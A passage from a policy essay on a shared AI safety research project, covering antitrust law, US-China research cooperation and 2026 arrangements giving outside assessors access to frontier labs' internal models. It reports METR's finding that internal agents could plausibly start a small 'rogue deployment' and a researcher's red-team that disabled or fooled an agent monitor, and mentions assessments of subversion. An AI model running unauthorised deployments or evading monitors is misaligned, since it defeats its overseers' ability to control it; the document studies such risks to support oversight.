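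The best evidence that these doubts affect behaviour concerns distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified to Congress that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify it, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Companies could usefully share signs of suspicious accounts, where the accounts' traffic comes from and how they behave, none of which seems likely to help companies raise prices. But Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, and Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit their cooperation.

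A shared project could settle most of this in advance. Its members would sign a standing agreement that let researchers report the flaw, the affected models and any known fix, but not prices, release plans or customers' names. Each company would then decide for itself whether to withdraw its model, because a joint decision would raise the same problem as an agreed delay.

### Agreeing to delay a release

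An agreement between competitors to hold back a product looks like a restriction of output, which courts usually condemn per se. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applies this rule to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed for dangerous models. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, the developers would all stop work on similar models until they had adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on what the developers promise.

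| Version of the scheme | What developers promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing; each decides alone | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to stop when a member's model fails | High, and perhaps illegal per se |
| Common auditor | Separate contracts to stop when the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed | Considerable, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | Nothing; the law orders the pause | None |

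A pause works better if developers commit to it, check on each other and punish anyone who cheats. But Felstead points out that the same features would help prove that an illegal agreement existed. A voluntary pause is legally safer, but each company has reason to fear that its competitors will carry on.

Even a court that applied the rule of reason might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to test that argument.

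A shared project could run into the same difficulty by accident. If its members all promised it 60 days with each new model before release, and would otherwise have released their models sooner, a plaintiff could call this an agreed delay. Just Security raises a similar concern about companies that might want to give the US government more than the 30 days before release that a 2026 executive order requested. The project could reduce the risk by working alongside each company's own testing, with no promise to hold back the release. A law requiring early access would reduce it further.

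### European law

European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those that bring enough benefit, give consumers a fair share of it and impose only necessary restrictions. The EU has special rules for research agreements, and its 2023 regulation states that cooperation is most likely to bring progress if the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". A shared safety project would fit that description well if some members supplied models and others supplied compute or independent experts. An agreement to delay a release would be harder to defend in Europe too.

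The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Because the law requires these steps, companies don't have to agree among themselves to take them.

### Whether the law should change

Lehane and Felstead largely agree about ordinary research, although Lehane thinks OpenAI needs no waiver and Felstead argues for clearer protection. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most of this research, but he worries that companies abandon useful projects because their lawyers cannot be sure they are legal. He recommends new guidance and an exemption modelled on the one for cyber threats. He would also amend the 1993 Act to allow pauses that are short, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

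The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise took place without any such change, and OpenAI was in talks with its competitors without one, which supports Lehane's position. But Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all previously suggested that antitrust concerns impede cooperation on security. The evidence will probably never be complete, because nobody keeps a record of the collaborations that companies decided against on legal advice.

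The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July 2026, would go much further than guidance. It would protect companies that exchange information or "assistance" to deal with specified AI risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and a substantial loss of human control over AI. Assistance includes hardware, data and staff, so the bill could cover much of what members would contribute to a shared project.

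It would also protect agreed delays, as long as the companies first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The Department could still ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the overall risk. In a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk.

That condition suits tests for weapons-related abilities but would be hard for dual-use research to meet. An interpretability method, for example, might expose deception and also help a company build a better product. The bill allows only an "insubstantial part" of an action to serve other purposes, so members might still need the 1993 Act for such work. Research on bias or everyday reliability would usually fall outside the bill. The notices of agreed delays would also be secret, so the public could not easily tell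 whether companies were using safety as an excuse.

Critics in the government object to both the companies' motive for seeking an antitrust exemption and its likely effect. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration reacted similarly to the companies' request for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

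The experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November were also wary, though the Chamber asked them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, not about joint research. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One argued that the Professional Engineers case may prevent agencies from weighing safety against a loss of competition.

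Congress may not pass an AI antitrust exemption soon. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. A source quoted by Claims Journal in September said that the Schiff–Banks bill was part of the defence legislation, but that any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. A shared project could start without the exemption if it notified the authorities, kept commercial information from its members and let each company make its own release decisions.

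## Research that rival states could do together

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers under the laws of one country. The United States and China also compete for military and political power, and no court could make either government keep a promise to share research. Each government has to consider how a finding would help the other, so research that makes both countries' AI safer can still seem to be against its interests.

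Rivals have shared safety technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and the Americans could explain the early devices without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. In AI research, safety work is rarely so easy to separate from sensitive work, because many safety findings are dual-use.

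Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival:

- the research could advance AI in general, including its dangerous abilities
- it could strengthen the rival's AI more than one's own
- it could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in the country's computer networks
- it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

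How much the second risk matters depends on how hostile the two states are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint study is worth 10 to the leading state in avoided accidents, but improves its own AI by 1 and its rival's by 4, so its advantage shrinks by 3. If the leader counts each unit of lost advantage as a loss of 2, it still gains 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. If it counts each unit as a loss of 4, it ends up with 10 − 4 × 3 = −2 and refuses. As relations get worse, the two states will only do research together that hardly improves anyone's AI.

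### Which research carries the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which governments or experts had already begun or proposed cooperation. They judged cooperation on verification and protocols less difficult than on infrastructure and evaluations, but did not rule out any of the four.

| Area | Example | Main reason in favour | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | It checks claims that a state has already made | Inspectors may see other secrets, or a partner may hide a backdoor |
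| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Both sides already have most of the knowledge | States may push for rules that suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Members can more easily notice what a rival is doing on it | The same machines can serve harmful projects |
| Evaluations | A joint test of hacking ability | Testing a model does not in itself improve it | Test methods may reveal how to get more out of a model |

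Suppose the United States and China agreed to report every training run above a certain size. An inspector could verify the reports if each chip counted its operations and signed the total with a key that its owner could not alter. The inspector would add up the totals and compare them with the declared figure, without seeing the model or its training data. The Open Skies Treaty followed the same principle by letting states fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

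The technology for this is still immature, and it would have to withstand physical tampering by the chips' owner. Developing it might also require each side to reveal how its hardware works. A dishonest partner could build in a flaw and later use it to fake compliance, so the paper suggests developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. But joint development has a large advantage, because neither government is likely to trust an inspection tool that the other built alone.

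Protocols are even safer, since they mostly record what both sides already know. But writing them involves more negotiation than discovery, so an institution that produced only protocols would be a standards body rather than a shared safety project.

Evaluations are harder for rival states to do together because good testers try to draw out everything a model can do, and their methods can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into products. Tests for weapons-related abilities also require knowledge that governments keep secret. Tests for false or biased answers avoid that problem, and so does basic research on what makes a test reliable.

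A shared safety project would mainly pool compute and test frontier models, which are both in the harder half of this ranking. A project that included the United States and China would therefore need a narrower programme than one among allies. One option in the paper, an international research cluster comparable to CERN, comes close to such a project. The cluster would also try out verification tools on its own machines.

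The paper covers the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, and it leaves out several kinds of research that a project might do. Theoretical work and research on small models with deliberate flaws should do well on the same four tests, because they need neither secrets nor a frontier model. Research on alignment training methods should do badly, since these methods often make a model more useful to whoever has it.

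### Areas of mutual interest

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* labels some topics "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would want to share widely because sharing would benefit them. Its examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents, assessments of how well risk-management frameworks work, and some tests of dangerous abilities.

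*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists filters that keep child abuse material and bioweapon instructions out of training data, ways to manage the risks of open-weight models, standard protocols for AI agents, and hardware that can prove a state is keeping an agreement. But someone could use a bioweapons filter in reverse to find the documents it was meant to remove.

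The main disagreement is over testing for dangerous abilities. Bucknall and colleagues see joint evaluation as one of the harder areas, while the 2026 Consensus calls better tests of these abilities a shared global interest and says they may be critical within months. Much of this disagreement disappears if states share warnings without sharing methods. The 2025 Consensus argues that a country may want to tell others that a new system could help criminals everywhere, but that techniques for drawing out more dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share. For example, China could warn the United States that a particular open-weight model helps novices with a pathogen, but keep its test questions secret.

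A government that expects an attack soon has more reason to accept the risks of cooperation. By 2026, several developers had said they could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

The lists' agreement on topics such as verification is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and at least three others contributed to both the Bucknall paper and the 2025 Consensus, which cites the paper. The Consensus does have broader support, however. Contributors to the 2026 edition came from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 2025 edition states that its contributors spoke only for themselves, and the 2026 contributors did not all agree on which topics should come first.

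*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) used a third method, looking for overlap in more than 40 policy and company documents. This is a good way to find topics for diplomats to discuss, but two governments can worry about the same risk and still be unable to study it together safely.

### What the institutes have tested together

Governments have made the most practical progress on evaluations, although only among countries on fairly good terms. They set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United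 States. China is not a member. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK took over as coordinator after a meeting in San Diego.

The first joint exercise, in November 2024, was a pilot. Members ran tests on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and shared findings on how differences in method affected the results, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has separate chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin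 and Telugu.

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two parts. In the part Singapore led, two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks, with about 1,200 tools, in nine languages. The institutes wanted to know whether the agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and human speakers of each language checked those judgments.

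Agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Pass rates in an earlier exercise on conversation had reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that is safe in conversation may be much less safe when it can act.

The judges were not reliable enough to replace people. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). This is a practical reason for broad membership, because a project without speakers of these languages might accept lenient judgments and miss failures.

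In the other part, the UK, Australia and the European Union ran two open models on public tests of hacking skill and varied the settings. Doubling the text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test software mattered more for interpreting the results. The agents ran into them in 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their skill.

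These exercises avoided many of the dangers of joint evaluation by using public tests and focusing on method. There are limits to what even friendly governments will share. Canada's institute argues for openness about evaluations but would withhold test data on weapons and hacking.

Membership also does not guarantee equal influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that most participants are high-income countries and that the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise. Four institutes made substantial design contributions without leading, and Kenya's was the only one of them that did not run the models itself.

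### Contact between the United States and China

Scientists in rival states have more contact with each other than their governments do. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner. However, the data stop before 2023, and most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have identified verification as a possible area for cooperation.

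Testing methods have also begun to converge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Lab assesses frontier risks in much the same way as American and British evaluators. But it adds that Chinese developers in general had not yet adopted systematic tests for dangerous abilities.

The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments published statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text an "AI Dialogue". The American text schedules the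 next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". Both passages describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits and promise a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither mentions joint research.

Officials have added little to these texts. On 28 September, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that the dialogue had begun.

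Joint research is therefore not yet part of the official agenda. The incident channel may be the easiest way to introduce it, because the two sides will need to agree on what counts as an incident and what a warning should contain. Technical experts could work on both questions without exchanging models or test methods.

### A few allies or many countries

A small group of allies could go further by vetting staff to a common standard, agreeing on security rules and perhaps allowing work with unreleased models. Having fewer members also reduces the risk of a leak. If each member had a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, independent of the others, a project with five members would have about a 5% chance of at least one leak in a year, and a project with 30 members about 26%. In practice the risk depends more on who the members are and what each can copy, but a developer would probably see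 a larger group as less safe.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to a later phase. The partnership would develop advanced models while chip restrictions kept China from competing at the frontier. To reassure other states, it would accept monitoring like that used in arms control. One objection is that China would see such a partnership as a competitor, even if it did excellent safety research. A project that only did research and trained no frontier models would be less threatening, unless its founders also used it to keep a lead.

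The best argument for a broad body is that an accident or attack can start anywhere. A project of American allies could study Chinese open-weight models but would not be invited to examine the unreleased ones, and Chinese regulators would have little reason to act on its findings. Governments are more likely to accept results from a body in which their own scientists have a say. The institutes' tests also show that countries outside the main AI powers can contribute knowledge that the leaders lack. But a body open to everyone could handle few secrets, and its members might spend much of their time arguing over standards.

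The project could start with a few members and admit more later, which would give it some of the advantages of both a small and a large group. The founders could begin work sooner, learn which security rules are practical and show results before asking others to join. But later applicants may distrust rules they did not help to write, and the founders may find reasons to keep them out. The founders' promise to admit more members would be more believable if they published the conditions for admission at the start, including the required security standards and contributions.

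*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would include China from the start and expand the work in stages. The United States and China would first exchange information and set up secure channels between officials, then make voluntary commitments and invest in shared research infrastructure, and finally reach a formal agreement. This order suits verification much better than the allied plan, because China would have little reason to trust verification tools that its rivals had finished before inviting it to join.

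A shared project could therefore set membership separately for each kind of work. A few allies would handle borrowed models and dangerous tests under strict security. Any country willing to contribute could join the work on languages, incidents and basic measurement, so it could help to define an AI incident, for example, without access to a developer's weights. The United States and China would both need to take part in verification from the start.

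## Getting access to the most capable models from every developer

A shared project would depend on a few companies for the models it most needed to study, no matter who its members were. In 2026, four developers showed an outside assessor their strongest internal models, and two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, also agreed to let assessors work on their premises. These agreements are the best evidence so far of what developers will accept.

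### Why a developer might refuse

The most serious worry is that someone will steal or imitate the model, and attackers also target outside research groups. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits, as METR (2026) disclosed that August. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

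Visitors can leak a company's methods even when the weights stay in the building, because they remember what they read. In October 2026 three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) traces the dispute to a report alleging that they had shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell visitors less, even under a generous access agreement.

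Providing access also takes engineers' time, because they have to prepare records, explain their systems and check drafts for secrets. If a model is outdated after a year, a six-week wait before release shortens its commercial life by more than a tenth. A project can avoid most of this delay by doing its work while the company runs its own tests.

A developer may also fear lawsuits and embarrassment, especially if its results appear next to a competitor's. Once an outsider has warned a company in writing that its monitoring doesn't work, anyone its AI later harms could use the warning in court. Refusing to check is risky too, since a court may treat it as negligence, but company lawyers often prefer not to create a written record. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on aviation accidents out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to obstruct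 its investigations. A similar rule could cover the project's reports while leaving victims free to gather their own evidence.

### What partial coverage misses

A project with access to four of five developers might seem to have done 80% of the job. That would be true only if all five were equally risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four careful developers each have a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in a year and the fifth has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one accident is then

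1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.80 = 34.8%.

If access lets the project halve a developer's risk, working with the four careful developers lowers the total risk to 27.7%. Working only with the fifth lowers it to 26.7%, a larger reduction than the other four provide together.

Replies to the Future of Life Institute's survey suggest that the careful developers are also the most likely to agree to give access. A voluntary project could therefore end up with detailed information about the safest companies and little about the rest. Its published methods would still help a company that refused access but chose to use them, though nobody outside the company could check whether it had.

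The project could also have access to only some of a company's models. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If the project got access to models only once they went on sale, it would never get access to the ones kept internal.

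### A game of trust or enforcement

A simple game can show when developers might grant access voluntarily. Each developer either grants the project deep access or refuses. If all grant it, each gains 3, because everyone gets better safety research and nobody falls behind. If none do, each gets 0. A developer that grants access alone loses 2. The result depends on how much a developer gains by refusing while the others grant access.

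| Developer's choice | The others grant access | The others refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Grant access | 3 | −2 |
| Refuse, when holding out pays little | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse, when holding out pays well | 4 | 0 |

If one of two developers thinks the other will grant access with probability p, its expected payoff from granting access is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2. If refusing brings only 1 when the other grants access and 0 when it doesn't, the expected payoff from refusing is p. Granting access is then better when 5p − 2 > p, or p > 1/2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate only if it trusts the other enough to do the same.

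If a developer gains 4 by holding out while its rival grants access, refusing is worth 4p, where p is the probability that the rival grants access. Granting access would then be better only if p were above 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer refuses even though both would be better off agreeing. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will cooperate expects the most from holding out.

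A penalty F for refusing access changes the condition to p > 2 − F. A penalty of 1.5 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt with the same threshold as before, one half. With a penalty above 2, each developer grants access whatever it expects the other to do. So moderate enforcement can be enough if the companies already trust each other somewhat.

Trust becomes harder with more companies. Suppose there are five, and a single refusal leaves every company that grants access with −2 and every company that refuses with 0, except when only one refuses. To grant access, a developer then needs to believe there is a more than one-half probability that all four others will too. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must be at least 84% sure of each, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

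A conditional contract, which takes effect only when every developer has signed, could solve part of this problem. No company can then end up as the only one granting access, and a company that refuses to sign gets 0 instead of 4 because the others don't grant access either. But this gives every company a veto, and each still has a reason to break the contract once it is in force. A contract that takes effect when four of the five companies have signed removes the veto but lets the fifth hold out.

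A developer's incentive to grant access depends on what the project does. Public comparisons of developers resemble a stag hunt, because business customers and insurers would notice which developer had refused to take part. Research with widely useful results is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that refuses access can still use the published findings while keeping its own methods secret. In both cases, a tight race makes refusing more attractive, while secure facilities make it less attractive by reducing the risk of granting access.

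The events of 2026 fit both games. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would have embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive published his essay on slowing development the same day, and Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. That looks like a stag hunt, in which one company's move reassured another. The later disputes over redactions and narrow access are consistent with each company also wanting to reveal less than its rivals.

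### What METR's industry report obtained

The widest voluntary access so far was for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the models' full written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them.

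METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find it or shut it down. METR expected this to change within months.

The report assessed companies at a particular time instead of single models before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this approach as much more promising for risks from misaligned models, because internal models and monitoring change between releases. The approach suits a shared project for the same reason. The progress report also describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and tried to get past the software that watches its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the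 monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, so METR judged that existing models would find it very hard to do the same. An outsider with access only to a finished model could not have found the weakness or learned why it was less serious than it looked.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes after reading their comments.

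However, any company could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth developer declined, was never invited, or started and then withdrew. METR also mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the study's design and some smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

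The limits matter more for a shared project than they did for METR, because comparison across developers is one of the best reasons to have such a project, and METR gave up most of it to get access. A project with secure funding and a contractual right to access wouldn't need to please the companies as much, but the companies would also have less reason to let it in.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

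On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

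Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace and kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access.

Among the first results of this kind of agreement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published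 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic did let METR disagree with it in public, and didn't use its right of redaction to suppress an inconvenient judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Other researchers cannot check that judgment, which is a harder problem. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them, so a second team might have reached a different answer from the same material.

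A trustworthy conclusion may be enough for a risk assessment, but researchers also need the underlying data and methods, because they build on each other's work. A shared project could keep the full evidence in a secure archive and give a second, independent team access to it. That team could test the work without the project having to publish information that a competitor could use.

### OpenAI's four pilots

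On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave. The terms of these agreements differ considerably.

Apollo Research planned to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine the four claims about subversion described earlier. It would publish one report on what training rewarded and another on testing, internal use and detection. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,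 Apollo can say so.

The most fully described agreement is Transluce's with OpenAI, set out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff get six weeks on site from early December to review how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, at least one internal-only. They can also read the models' full reasoning, selected tests, many records of earlier runs and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. OpenAI provides compute, equipment and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

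Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee would learn of a serious flaw in an internal-only model, but regulators and other developers might not. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and it expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

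METR's main assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In an announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI promises METR samples from relevant checkpoints, records from training and tests, and monitoring results. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

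Goodfire's pilot is the least like an independent assessment. Its interpretability researchers will look inside models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. They will work mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well make models safer, but a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying so recently is a poor choice to judge whether OpenAI is telling the truth.

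### Altman's pledge and the White House Accord

Critics compared the pilots with what Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

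OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both accounts can be true, because the pilots go further than most earlier testing by outsiders but still give much narrower access than an employee has.

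Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said discussions were continuing. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

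The announcement's vague wording helps explain the dispute. OpenAI had promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data, but gave no number and did not say who would choose. A very narrow selection might satisfy that promise and still be useless for deciding whether training rewards subversion. The same vagueness made OpenAI's 20% compute pledge hard to enforce.

OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the agreed text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out a four-point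 plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Anthropic describes the audit part as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

By that description, OpenAI's claim is reasonable, because a company can hire an auditor without giving it an employee's access. The pilots can therefore meet the Accord but fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI is quietly replacing Altman's pledge with the Accord's weaker promise.

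The Accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In early December the signatories set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have held a meeting of independent board members to review compliance by the same date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The government was already considering whether to make the Accord binding when the companies signed it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

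### Contracts and reciprocity

A contract is the quickest way to get access for research and the only one of these methods that can cover whatever the parties choose. The 2026 agreements suggest some terms that a shared project should insist on:

- a schedule that names the models, training runs, checkpoints and records, or a rule for choosing them that the developer doesn't control
- a deadline for answering each request for more access, and a public list of refusals like the one Transluce plans
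- redaction only for listed reasons, with a neutral reviewer to settle disputes
- the right to publish conclusions about internal-only models, even if the details stay secret
- public notice when a developer leaves

The project also needs to offer developers something in return for access. Its safety findings should stay open to everyone, but it could reserve other benefits for those that take part, such as a detailed private report, free testing, help from its engineers and a say in the research agenda. METR's private reports to each participant already work somewhat like this.

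Reciprocity works best among companies that care about their reputation with customers and staff. It has little effect on a developer that has no serious safety team and would not read the private report.

### Public computing and purchasing

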